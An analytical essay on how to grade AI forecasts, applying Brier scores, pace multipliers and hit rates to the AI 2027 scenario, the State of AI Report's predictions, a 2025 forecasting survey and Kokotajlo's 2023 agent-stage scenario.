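Suppose two people forecast whether a developer will release a certain kind of model within 12 months. An optimist gives it 70% and a sceptic gives it 10%. The developer releases the model in month 18. The optimist's Brier score is 0.49 and the sceptic's is 0.01. These scores would be the same if the developer had never released the model.

The optimist may still have had the better idea of when the release would come. Checking that requires a probability for every possible date, which neither of them supplied. The simplest way to fill the gap is to assume a constant chance per month, so that the chance of no release by month t is e^(−λt), where λ is the monthly rate. The optimist left a 30% chance of no release by month 12, which makes λ about 0.100. The sceptic left 90%, which makes it about 0.0088. The probability density at month t, roughly the chance of a release in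 that particular month, is then

    f(t) = λ · e^(−λt)

    optimist:  f(18) ≈ 0.0165 per month
    sceptic:   f(18) ≈ 0.0075 per month

The optimist put more than twice as much probability as the sceptic on the month in which the release happened. The optimist would also have scored better, by varying margins, for a release in any other month before about month 27, and the sceptic would have scored better for a later one. The optimist gave a 0.2% chance to there being no release by the end of month 60, and the sceptic gave it 59%. Scoring by density distinguishes a late release from no release, which the score at month 12 cannot do.

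Most people find probability densities hard to think about, and asking the same yes-or-no question at several deadlines works nearly as well. The table uses the constant monthly rates and a release in month 18.

| Deadline | Optimist's probability | Optimist's Brier score | Sceptic's probability | Sceptic's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | 45% | 0.20 | 5% | 0.00 |
| Month 12 | 70% | 0.49 | 10% | 0.01 |
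| Month 18 | 84% | 0.03 | 15% | 0.73 |
| Month 24 | 91% | 0.01 | 19% | 0.66 |
| Average | | 0.18 | | 0.35 |

With no release by month 24, the averages would have been 0.56 for the optimist and 0.02 for the sceptic.

Scoring a forecast at a single deadline makes sense when somebody had to act by that date. If a regulator needed rules in force by month 12, the optimist's forecast would have caused a useless rush, even though the model came out six months later. Several deadlines, or a probability density over dates, work better when the aim is to find out who understood the trend. Claude's computer use missed the date in Daniel Kokotajlo's 2023 scenario by 22 days, and a single deadline penalizes that miss as much as one of 22 years.

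The grader has to choose the rule before the outcome is known, because each forecaster will afterwards favour the rule that gives them the better score. Another reason is that "70% by month 12" implies nothing about month 18, so the constant monthly chance is the grader's own assumption. The optimist may have thought that developers were about to try one promising method, and that if it failed, nothing would happen for years. In that case the optimist's probability density at month 18 could be lower than the sceptic's. A forecaster who expects to be judged on timing should give probabilities for three or four dates at the start.

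### Measuring the pace of a scenario

A scenario about the future usually comes without probabilities, but a grader can still measure how far the world has moved along it. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published such a scenario, *AI 2027*, on 3 April 2025, with figures for test scores, company revenues and computing power. They graded its first nine months in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, using a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed the scenario implied. A multiplier of 0.5 means that the world moved half as fast as the scenario implied.

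Their overall figure was about 65% of the predicted pace, but the parts varied widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. That is 2.5 of the predicted 13 points, or about a fifth of the pace, assuming linear progress. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. Computing power was mostly on pace, though the size of the largest single training run was very uncertain.

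Combining these into one number requires weights, and the choice of weights changed the result substantially. Seven of the 15 quantitative predictions were about computing power. Averaging all 15 equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The writers instead averaged within each category and then across categories, which gives 58–66%. In a hypothetical case with seven compute predictions at 100% of the pace and four other categories with two predictions each at 50%, the average over predictions is 73% and the average over categories is 60%.

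The writers used categories to keep the compute forecasts from dominating the score, since they were mainly unsure what a given amount of computing power would achieve. This is a good reason, because seven related figures shouldn't count as seven separate forecasts. Their choice also produced the less flattering result. But someone else could draw the categories differently and get another number, so it would be better to publish the weights along with the forecast.

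An error in the original forecast caused a similar problem. The forecasters had published a graph of how the 80% time horizon, the length of task at which an agent succeeds four times in five, would grow at the speed of *AI 2027*. The line they drew did not match the central run of the model that it was supposed to show. Progress in 2025 was 0.66 times the pace of the published line and 1.04 times the pace of the central run, and the forecasters reported both figures. A score should use the published line, because it was the only one readers could have relied on.

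The hardest category was uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up software research. The scenario's writers later decided that they had overestimated uplift in early 2025, partly because a METR experiment found that programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, told a reader that its estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. The group believed that uplift had grown, but it had barely moved when measured from the original, higher estimate. The group said this "arguably" made the grade too harsh. On the blog Second Thoughts, Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, similarly said that an uplift figure of 17% mostly reflected a change in their view of how high uplift was, rather than how fast it was growing.

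A grader should report a forecaster's error about the current state separately from the error about the rate of change, because each calls for different advice. A single multiplier doesn't show which error the forecaster made.

The scenario scored better when outsiders assessed it using other methods. *Checking in on AI-2027*, written in the autumn of 2025, estimated that progress was about a month behind the scenario. That is about five months of predicted progress in the six months since the scenario was published, or about 83% of the predicted pace, which is close to the median across individual predictions.

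These percentages don't measure how accurate the writers' beliefs were, because the scenario wasn't their middle estimate. They have since added a note that 2027 was their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their medians were somewhat later. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a co-writer suggested thinking of it as "an 80th percentile fast scenario". If four out of five of the futures they had in mind were slower than the scenario, they should have expected a multiplier below 1. At 65% of the pace, the scenario's year of explosive progress would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. That fits Kokotajlo's median of 2028 at the time of publication, so his stated belief looked about right even though the scenario was too fast.

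### When the grade keeps changing

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to 70–90% of the pace in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, depending on which measures they used and how they combined them. Some of the increase came from the AI Futures Project's removal of old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores and the late-2025 compute figures. Removing them is sensible for estimating how fast AI is moving now, but it makes the new estimate misleading as a record of the original forecasts, because the miss on SWE-Bench no longer counts.

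The worst result in the new set was for public concern about AI, as measured by a survey. The writers wondered whether they should have picked a better measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. In the discussion of *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, a reader replied that the writers' impression came from people who already follow AI, and that the survey deserved more trust. One of the writers agreed that this was true for anyone with no other evidence, but also passed on a suggestion to drop the category, on the grounds that public awareness doesn't change how fast AI progresses.

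That point is correct about timelines, and the reader accepted it, but it is also an argument for removing the largest error after seeing the result. A fair solution is to keep two scores, one for everything the scenario predicted and one for the parts that relate to speed. The same rule would have to apply to revenue, where the scenario did well.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level that *AI 2027* had forecast for five months later. They based this on METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. Within three months, the same writers had therefore found the scenario too fast on average but too slow on how much AI speeds up progress, which is central to its plot.

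In August, the most aggressive version of their forecasting model, with Kokotajlo's settings, gave less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. If the figure of 1.7 is right, that forecast gets a Brier score of at least 0.92 and a log score of at least 3.2. But METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall speed-up of only 1.3, which would mean the event didn't happen and the Brier score is less than 0.002. When the outcome is itself an estimate, the grader should give the score under each plausible value.

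### Hits, misses and half credit

Many published predictions have neither a probability nor a trajectory, so a grader can only count how many came true. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has ended each edition since 2018 with about ten such predictions for the next twelve months, and the next edition grades them all. Of the 69 predictions graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partials and 23 were misses. A partial was right about the direction but failed a specific condition, for example when the predicted event happened but its size was wrong.

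The score depends heavily on how much a partial counts, especially for the most recent set, which had two hits, five partials and three misses.

| Partials count as | All 69 predictions | The 10 made in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 48% | 20% |
| Half a hit | 57% | 45% |
| Hits | 67% | 70% |

The 2025 predictions were the report's worst ever by the strict count, which gives no credit for partly correct predictions. If these partials count as hits, the 2025 predictions did as well as those of the previous two years. The report publishes both the strict figure and one that gives partials half credit. It warns readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion", since the same people make and grade the predictions.

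Even the strict hit rate of 48%, which counts partials as misses, is hard to interpret because nobody knows how confident the forecasters were. A 50% probability on every prediction would have produced a Brier score of 0.25, and 90% on every prediction would have produced 0.43. The hit rate also doesn't show how difficult the predictions were. The report notes that most of them concerned unusual events, and that predicting nothing unusual would have scored well but provided little information, as with the Metaculus question.

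Most of the misses were errors of timing. In 2018 the report predicted that access to chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would become an explicit part of the trade war between the US and China, and in 2019 it graded this a miss. By 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report defends the strict grading because it had predicted an event within a year. That is right for a twelve-month prediction, but an extra column showing when each missed event eventually happened would be easy to add and would separate the late events from those that never happened.

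The report also broke down 59 earlier predictions by topic. With half credit for partly correct predictions, those about industry scored 75% and those about investment scored 38%. Only four predictions were about investment, and one more hit would have raised their score to 63%, so the gap is weak evidence that the report's predictions are better on companies' products than on their deals.

### Forecasts of numbers

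In a survey of forecasts for 2025, 421 people answered the same questions. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest, which organised the survey. Most participants were early in their careers in AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
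|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research (1 = strong human solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software bugs | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, operating a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
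| Americans who named technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecasts were close on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They missed revenue by nearly half. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, shortly after the survey opened, which raised the starting scores to 71.7% on SWE-Bench and 24% on FrontierMath, so anyone who answered a week later had a large advantage. The choice of starting score also affects the grade, since the pace multiplier for the SWE-Bench median is 0.78 with a starting score of 55% and 0.56 with o3's score.

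Four of the questions asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official rating of its models' danger in a particular area. The median participant gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49. Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 that answering 50% to every question would have scored. The fourth question, on persuasion, has no answer because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

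Three questions are too few to say much about skill, and they aren't independent. A single strong model could raise every rating at once, just as o3 raised two test scores on the same day. If n questions have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

    n / (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, the five tests in the table would be worth about 1.7 questions. Someone who was right about all five may have been right about one thing.

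Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. The outcome fell within 87% of the ranges for SWE-Bench but only 58% for revenue. The average over the seven questions in the table was 77%, close to the 80% expected from good calibration. However, the 111 people who gave a range for revenue all faced the same surprise, so their ranges amount to one test of the group rather than 111 separate tests.

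The survey also couldn't settle the larger disagreement about when human-level machines will arrive. Participants who expected them by 2030 forecast the five test results slightly less accurately than those who expected them later, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Someone can expect AI test scores to rise quickly and still think that they have little to do with replacing workers. Accurate forecasts of test scores over one year are therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is right about the next ten years.

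The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra came third in the survey. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she judged that she had been somewhat too optimistic about nearly every test and far too low on revenue, which she had predicted would be about $17 billion. One possible excuse was that she had misread the question as asking for the whole year's revenue, which did come to about $17 billion. She rejected it because she had calculated her forecast by multiplying the survey's starting figure, which was annualised.

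The other excuse is stronger, because the starting figure was out of date. Revenue at the end of 2024 was probably around $6.4 billion. Her multiplier would have turned that into about $24 billion, which is still too low but much closer. It is useful to score both her forecast against the published starting figure and her growth rate, but the growth rate score is a better measure of her judgement.

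### A forecast made weeks before the outcome

In July 2025, Greenblatt forecast the time horizon of GPT-5, which he expected OpenAI to release within three weeks (*Should we update against seeing relatively fast AI progress*, 2025). The previous model, o3, had a horizon of 1.5 hours. On the faster recent trend, horizons doubled every four months, and GPT-5 was coming four months after o3, so the trend implied 3 hours. He lowered this to a median of 2.75 hours because of early reports about the model, disappointing results from a rival, and doubts about how well the test worked on long tasks.

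METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. A Brier score is useless here because Greenblatt's forecast was a median, which is a 50% forecast by definition and scores 0.25 whatever happens. The size of the error is more informative. The forecast was 20% too high, which is about one month of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. A reader noted that without spurious failures, which had more to do with the test than with the model, the horizon would have been 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly the forecast. A grader should still use METR's main figure, because Greenblatt had named METR's evaluation and nobody had agreed on the adjustment beforehand.

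A 20% error should be judged against what simple methods would have predicted. Assuming no change since o3 gives 1.5 hours, a third too low. The four-month trend without adjustment gives 3 hours, 31% too high, so Greenblatt's adjustments helped. METR's older trend, a doubling every 210 days, gives about 2 hours 15 minutes, which is almost exactly right. One result can't show that the older trend was the better guide, and horizons have since grown much faster than it implied. But forecasters who want credit for skill should say in advance which simple method they are trying to beat.

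Greenblatt first wrote 3.5 hours because he thought o3's horizon was 2 hours. He later corrected the figure and explained why in a note at the foot of the post. A reader quoted the new figure before the release, so he made the correction before the outcome was known. The original figure would have been 53% too high. Without the note and some evidence of when he made the change, readers couldn't tell whether he had revised the forecast to fit the result.

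He also wrote in advance that a horizon above six hours would mean progress was fast and would probably stay fast. He warned that a result slightly below the trend would be hard to recognise, since it is hard to measure the difference between two hours and three.

The measure can also change between the forecast and the outcome. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), horizons since 2023 had doubled every 165 days on the old set of tasks and every 131 days on the new one, though the two estimates used slightly different sets of models. At those rates, horizons would grow 4.6-fold or 6.9-fold in a year. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the survey's forecasting period. A question about a test score should specify the version and how the question will be resolved if that version is no longer available.

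### Forecasters as their own judges

Nearly all of these grades come from the people who made the forecasts. This has advantages, because forecasters know what they meant and few outsiders would spend days on someone else's spreadsheet. Several also graded themselves strictly. But the way they judge unclear cases can determine the whole score, as Cotra's next set of forecasts shows.

In January 2026 she named ten tasks that AI might be able to do by the end of the year. She gave five of them about an 80% chance and five harder ones about 20%. In August, on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she judged that progress on them was 30–50% faster than she had expected. She considered one of the 20% forecasts, the publishable mathematics paper, "beaten in spirit" despite the doubts about the writing. Suppose that by the end of the year AI has done all five easier tasks and none of the other four hard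 ones. Her average Brier score would then be 0.04 if the paper counts as a failure and 0.10 if it counts as a success.

Her judgment of the paper counted against her own forecast, so it doesn't suggest bias in her favour. Still, someone with no stake in the result should make that judgment and write down the reasons.

Cotra delegated much of the checking to two AI models, Fable and Sol. They disagreed about whether an AI had already organised a child's birthday party from start to finish. Fable judged that this had probably happened without anyone documenting it, and Sol disagreed. Cotra leaned towards Sol's view but marked the case unclear. Fable also judged at first that AI could make a coherent four-minute film from a one-paragraph prompt. When Cotra asked both models for the best specific examples, they gave simpler scenes, such as fish swimming around. AI graders can save a lot of time,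 but their verdicts aren't very useful without examples that a person can check.

A check before the deadline can also understate how many tasks AI will complete in time. A task that AI has done stays done, so the August count could rise but not fall. Cotra mentions another bias that applies to most forecasts in this field. She chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. Clear resolution criteria make a forecast gradable, but they can also make progress look faster than it is on work that is hard to specify.

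Memory is a less reliable way to judge forecasts than any of these. Cotra had the impression that in earlier years she had made the opposite mistake, underestimating test results and overestimating practical use, but she said it was hard to tell because she had registered no clear predictions. Most claims to have foreseen the rise of agents have the same weakness. Forecasters and their readers remember the predictions that came true and forget the ones that didn't. The only remedy is a complete list of predictions written before the outcomes are known, like the State of AI Report's, which keeps the misses alongside the hits.

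Grading every sentence of a forecast can still miss some of its claims. In its section on late 2025, *AI 2027* says that the training environments that taught its fictional model to write code and browse the web also made it a good hacker. In their review, the writers graded the claim about hacking. They found that AI was already very helpful to human hackers, but were unsure how well it hacked alone. They graded the next sentence, about bioweapons, as on track. They did not grade the premise about agent training, that developers train their models in environments for coding and browsing.

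That premise could be checked, and it holds for OpenAI. In February 2025, two months before the scenario came out, the company had already described training deep research on browsing tasks, so the part about browsing deserves little credit. OpenAI announced codex-1, trained on real coding tasks, the month after the scenario was published. The sentence also claims that the same environments produced the skill at hacking. To test that, a developer would have to train two copies of a model, one with those environments and one without, and compare how well each breaks into computers.

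## Grading the forecasts made between 2023 and early 2025

*AI 2027* assumed that developers would train their models as agents. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its writers, had openly forecast this in November 2023, when the closest product on sale was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to call functions. His forecast is a good example for the grading procedure because he gave a calendar quarter for each step, and two people who disagreed with him put numbers on it.

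The forecast comes from *AI Timelines*, a three-hour written discussion dated 10 November 2023 in Kokotajlo's list of posts. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, was joined by Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy and Ege Erdil of Epoch AI. Each estimated how long it would take until AI could do 99% of the jobs that people then did remotely. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

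Near the end, Kokotajlo wrote a six-stage scenario and asked how much each stage would raise the others' belief in "AGI by 2027". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.

1. **First quarter of 2024.** A developer releases a bigger, better model than GPT-4. It reads screenshots and produces keystrokes, mouse clicks and images.
2. **Third quarter of 2024.** The developer fine-tunes that model to be an agent, and the public reacts as it did to ChatGPT.
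3. **First quarter of 2025.** A still bigger model in a better scaffold plays some games decently at the first try.
4. **Third quarter of 2025.** The developer keeps training a newer model on its customers' tasks, and millions of people treat it as a coworker.
5. **First quarter of 2026.** The next version does nearly all of its developer's AI research.
6. **Third quarter of 2026.** Superintelligence arrives.

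### The agent stage, clause by clause

The forecast for the third quarter of 2024 contains at least five claims with the same deadline, 30 September 2024. A single verdict on all of them would hide most of what happened.

On training, Kokotajlo predicted that the model would be "fine-tuned to be an agent". Fine-tuning includes imitation as well as learning from rewards, so the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained to operate a computer, fits his wording, though it came out 22 days late. The strict definition requires the model to learn from its own attempts. By that definition, OpenAI's Operator, a side product, was 3.8 months late, and OpenAI's o3, the first main model whose developer explicitly said it was trained this way, was 6.5 months late.

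The strict definition may not apply here, though. The scenario's clearest account of learning from results comes a year later, in the third quarter of 2025, when the model attempts customers' tasks and "is trained to succeed more often". If Kokotajlo meant that models would learn from imitation in 2024 and from reward in 2025, then o3 was five and a half months early. The match is imperfect, because OpenAI has not said that o3 was trained on customers' tasks. Kokotajlo's wording doesn't settle which sentence o3 should be graded against, so its release can count as either late or early.

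He also wrote that the developer would train the model on "tons of data". Anthropic described training on only a few pieces of simple software, which hardly fits. OpenAI didn't publish how much of o3's reinforcement learning involved tools. The first model with published numbers that most readers would accept as "tons" is Moonshot's Kimi K2, with more than 20,000 tools, in July 2025. That is a delay of nine to ten months if any developer counts, but this part of the forecast can't be graded if only the largest American companies do.

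The agent was supposed to be a general-purpose assistant. OpenAI sold its early agents as separate products for browsing, research and programming, and combined most of those abilities in ChatGPT agent in July 2025, again nine to ten months late. Arguably, o3 met the forecast earlier, since it could use every tool in ChatGPT. That would bring the delay back to six and a half months.

Another prediction was that users would be able to leave the agent running in the background. Deep research allowed this for one kind of work from early February 2025, about four months later than predicted, and Codex allowed it for programming from May.

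Kokotajlo's least accurate claim was that the public would have "another ChatGPT moment", using the agent for everything they had used ChatGPT for and more. This had not happened by the September 2024 deadline, though it has since come true for programmers. In 2026, one participant in the discussion dated the first real excitement about agents to o3, in the spring of 2025. Another agreed that programmers now treated the models as coworkers, but still used them mostly as chatbots at work.

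Kokotajlo also predicted that the agent would be able to write and debug code. This part of his forecast gets no credit, because he gave no success rate and GPT-4 in a scaffold could already do this sometimes.

The previous stage, the multimodal model of early 2024, also came late. Claude began using screenshots, keystrokes and mouse clicks in October 2024, almost seven months after the deadline, and it couldn't produce images.

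These delays look smaller when expressed as a pace. Kokotajlo wrote 325 days before the deadline for the agent stage, and o3 came out 523 days after he wrote, so progress ran at 0.62 times the scenario's speed. That is close to the 65% in *AI 2027*'s self-assessment of its first nine months. The pace is 0.94 if Claude's computer use marks the agent stage instead of o3, and about 0.53 if ChatGPT agent does.

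### A thought experiment or a prediction?

In early 2025 a reviewer, evidently Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, wrote under *AI Timelines* that Kokotajlo looked "somewhat too aggressive" about 2024, though not by a huge amount. He couldn't tell whether Kokotajlo had meant the scenario as his main expectation or as a fast case with perhaps a 25% chance. Kokotajlo answered that it was a thought experiment to find out what evidence would change people's minds, and that his median for AGI had been 2027, about a year later than in the scenario.

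What Kokotajlo wrote at the time supports his claim, which needed checking because forecasters often say this sort of thing after a miss. His median for automating remote jobs was four years from November 2023, or November 2027. The last stage of the scenario ends in September 2026, thirteen months earlier. Before any of the stages had happened, he also gave a 50% probability of AGI by 2027, which agrees with a median of 2027.

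After the others had answered, however, Kokotajlo said that they would be able to compare the next three years with the scenario. Erdil replied that its stages were too vague for anyone to decide whether they had happened. Kokotajlo agreed, said the scenario was hastily written, and asked for suggestions.

In 2026 he wrote that some of the stages had arrived a few months late, and that the world was roughly at the stage he had set for the third quarter of 2025. The exception was that models still didn't learn continually from experience, although developers were updating them about once a month. Someone else in the thread thought the world was arguably still a stage behind. Another doubted that customers' tasks were a big part of how developers improved their models. Erdil observed that his warning about vagueness had come true. "A few months late" fairly describes the forecasts of training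 and background work, but it is too generous for the forecast of the second ChatGPT moment.

Kokotajlo also wrote in 2026 that his real prediction would have been the scenario stretched by another one or two years. The scenario covered about 35 months. Spreading an extra 12 to 24 months evenly across it moves the deadline for the agent stage from September 2024 to between late January and mid-May 2025. Operator and o3 both came out in that window. Judged by his median, Kokotajlo was about right on agent training if the extra time is spread evenly, but he might have expected most of it to go into the later stages.

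Graders comparing forecasters' skill should also take Kokotajlo's employer into account. He was at OpenAI when he wrote the scenario, and OpenAI later released several of the models that fulfilled it. He may not have used confidential information, but he was better placed than an outsider to know the company's priorities.

### Why the scenario has no Brier score

A Brier score needs a probability, but Kokotajlo gave only a date for the agent stage, and we can't infer a probability from his tone. If he thought the stage had a 25% chance of arriving on time, his Brier score for the miss would be 0.06. At 50%, it would be 0.25. Treating his confident description as 100% would give the worst possible score, 1, but nobody who writes a story with five details believes that all of them will come true. Five independent claims, each with a 70% chance of being true, have a 17% chance of all being true.

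His other answers do put a ceiling on the number. A consistent forecaster's belief today equals the average of the beliefs that he or she expects to hold later. Let q be the probability that the agent stage follows on time once the multimodal model has appeared:

    belief now = q × (belief if it happens) + (1 − q) × (belief if it doesn't)

The belief after a miss can't be below zero, so q is at most the belief now divided by the belief if the stage happens. That limit is 50/65, or 77%, for Kokotajlo and 28/37, or 76%, for Cotra. For Erdil it is 6/12, so he can't consistently have given the agent stage more than an even chance. These are upper limits, so Kokotajlo's Brier score for the miss could be anything from 0 to 0.59.

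The participants' probabilities for AGI by 2027 can be scored. Before any of the stages, Kokotajlo gave 50%, Cotra 20% and Erdil 6%. If AGI arrives in time, their Brier scores, where lower is better, will be 0.25, 0.64 and 0.88. If it doesn't, they will be 0.25, 0.04 and 0.004. Someone will first have to decide what counts as AGI, and whether "by 2027" means before the year begins or before it ends.

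Kokotajlo later proposed a better version of the exercise. Each person would spend one to three hours writing a median future with dated stages, while the others asked what the vague parts meant. Then everyone would give probabilities for every stage of every scenario. He and others have run versions of this several times, and participants found the writing more useful than the discussion. The exercise removes doubt about whether a scenario is a prediction. It would also help to ask each writer how likely each stage is to arrive by its date, because a grader needs that probability.

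### How much the agent stage was worth as evidence

The table shows the probabilities of AGI by 2027 that Erdil and Kokotajlo said they would give at each stage, with Cotra's beside them. The ratio is the odds at each stage divided by the odds in the row above. For example, Kokotajlo goes from 50% (odds of 1 to 1) to 65% (odds of 1.86 to 1) at the agent stage, a ratio of about 1.9.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Ratio | Cotra | Ratio | Erdil | Ratio |
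|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | | 20% | | 6% | |
| Multimodal model | 50% | 1.0 | 28% | 1.6 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Agent | 65% | 1.9 | 37% | 1.5 | 12% | 2.1 |
| Bigger model, better scaffold | 70% | 1.3 | 50% | 1.7 | 15% | 1.3 |
| Training on customers' tasks | 90% | 3.9 | 75% | 3.0 | 30% | 2.4 |
| AI does the AI research | 95% | 2.1 | 87% | 2.2 | 95% | 44 |

All three participants thought the agent stage was moderate evidence for AGI by 2027, because they considered it about twice as likely to arrive on schedule in a world heading for AGI by then as in one that wasn't. That difference can't be attributed to agent training alone, since the stage also included a public sensation, a useful product and an early date. None of the participants said what they would conclude if a developer announced agent training but the other elements were missing.

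Kokotajlo's forecast moved most in percentage points, and Erdil's moved least. Measured in odds, Erdil's moved most and Cotra's least, so Erdil, the sceptic, treated the agent stage as more informative than the others did. The ranking by odds is not very reliable, because the forecasters answered quickly and in round numbers. If Kokotajlo was rounding to the nearest 5%, his odds could have changed by a factor of anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3.

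Continual training on customers' tasks changed every participant's estimate more than the agent stage did. In the scenario, the model's progress at that point "doesn't seem to top out", so the participants were probably responding more to the training's continued success than to a developer having tried it. Erdil's last ratio is very large mostly because of how he interpreted the wording. He read "basically doing all the work by itself" as a description of AGI, and said he would be far below 95% if the AI automated only research and not the rest of the company.

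These numbers can also help reveal that a stage was vaguely defined. In 2026 Erdil could no longer remember what he had pictured when he gave 30% to the stage with training on customers' tasks. He didn't think there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI within the next few years, so he concluded that he must have imagined something more impressive than what had happened. He placed the real world at about the 75th to 80th percentile of the speeds he had considered in 2023. If a forecaster says in advance how much an event would change his view, others can hold him to it only if they and he can recognise the event.

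Forecasters seem to have changed their timelines more because of how agents performed than because of how they were trained. Cotra's timelines had shortened by early 2025, mainly because agents were improving quickly at tasks that take people a few hours. Erdil cut his timeline from 40 years to 30 and singled out the companies' revenue, but thought progress in agency and long-term coherence had only stayed on trend. One participant did cite training directly, saying o1 and o3 were evidence that reinforcement learning could be scaled up a long way.

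### What they expected of the training itself

The dialogue also contains forecasts about training that attracted less attention than the scenario. Kokotajlo expected most of the training for AGI to consist of short predictions, with a "cherry on top" of long tasks. He thought that if pretraining used 100 trillion next-moment predictions, 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each (about eleven and a half days) would probably be enough, and perhaps fewer would do.

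That is one long task for every million short predictions, but long tasks make up a much larger share of the training when measured by duration. They add up to 100 trillion seconds, so if each short prediction counts as one second of experience, the two kinds of training are equal in duration. Kokotajlo gave 100 million long tasks as an upper figure, so he was allowing for them to take up to about half of the compute, and expecting less. Cotra had once put most of her weight on longer tasks, but by the time of the dialogue she agreed with him.

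A leading forecaster of the change never claimed that agent tasks would make up most of the training. His view is consistent with the published ratios, in which reinforcement learning of all kinds is usually the smaller part. But he was describing what AGI would require, and the ratios can't confirm that.

Cotra's forecast was more distinctive. She didn't expect models to transfer skills to new situations as well as people do, so she predicted that developers would train them "on exactly what we wanted them to do for us". An AI engineer would have an instinct for code, as a grizzly bear has for catching salmon, but might be hopeless at work it hadn't been trained to do.

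Cotra set no deadline, but she described the method very well. OpenAI trained codex-1 on real coding tasks, and Zhipu and Microsoft trained separate specialist models before merging them. The evidence on whether such training transfers to other tasks is more mixed. DeepSeek's training on search and code alone didn't carry over to other tool use, as Cotra would have expected, but training in Surge AI's simulated shop improved a model at unrelated tasks.

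### Scaffold optimists

The forecasts from the spring of 2023 were mostly about scaffolds, so they should not count as predictions of agent training. Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment, published *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023) that April, in the first weeks of AutoGPT. He expected that within a year there would be "an internet full of LLM-bots" thinking and acting. He said he was unsure of his predictions but gave no probability.

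By April 2024 this hadn't happened in any ordinary sense. The delay is hard to measure because Herd set no threshold for "full" and didn't say whether a bot that writes spam would count. His second expectation, that scaffolds would greatly increase what a model could do, has held up better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on software bugs was nearly twice as high with the best public scaffold as with a simple one.

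Herd reviewed the post himself around the turn of 2025 and admitted that progress had been slower than he expected. He had thought models would reason well step by step if a scaffold prompted them to. They didn't, and he now believed this was because people seldom write down all the steps of their thinking, so the training text contained too few examples. Fixing this took special training, as in OpenAI's o1. He had also assumed models could read web pages as code, but the code is messy, and agents improved once they could look at the page as an image. Finally, the companies had been more interested in building better models than better agents.

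Herd's first explanation supports the forecasters who expected training to matter, since it implies that better code around an unchanged model wasn't enough. But o1 was trained to reason, so it doesn't show that models had lacked practice at multi-step tasks. His explanation about web pages is weaker than it looks, because WebGPT had already browsed the web in text in 2021. However, OpenAI had to build a simplified browser for it, which is the kind of manual work that Herd says slowed everyone down.

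Kokotajlo had reached a similar view of the companies by November 2023. He had assumed that at least one of them would pursue the fastest route to AGI "with gusto", but no longer believed it. He thought the obstacle over the next five years might be tedious practical work and a lack of conviction, rather than computing power. In early 2025 another participant was still surprised at how little interest the companies took in agents. This lack of interest may explain some of the delay. But companies lose interest in methods that don't work, and OpenAI's early attempt to train a browsing model by reinforcement learning had brought little benefit.

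Herd ended his review by predicting that progress on agents would speed up because large organisations were turning towards them. He was right, though this prediction was much easier to make than his 2023 one. Within about four months, OpenAI had released Operator, deep research and o3.

Mowshowitz was more careful about AutoGPT, and his forecasts are harder to grade. He came closest to a dated prediction when he said that the agents of April 2023 were much worse than those that would exist in two weeks, "let alone two months or two years". The two-year prediction is clearly true, since o3 came out in April 2025. It was also nearly safe, because almost any software that attracts so much attention improves in two years.

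His qualification, "even without other AI improvements", is harder to grade. Testing it would require running the original GPT-4 in a 2025 scaffold and comparing its performance with AutoGPT's. The results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggest that the difference could be large, but that model is newer than GPT-4.

Mowshowitz also expected the tinkering to show "rapidly" which problems lay in the model and which needed only the right scaffold. This was too optimistic. Herd was still working out the answer at the end of 2024, and NVIDIA's comparison of one model in two scaffolds, before and after training, came later. Mowshowitz also remarked that AutoGPT's list of real accomplishments wouldn't stay empty for long, but "for long" is too vague to grade.

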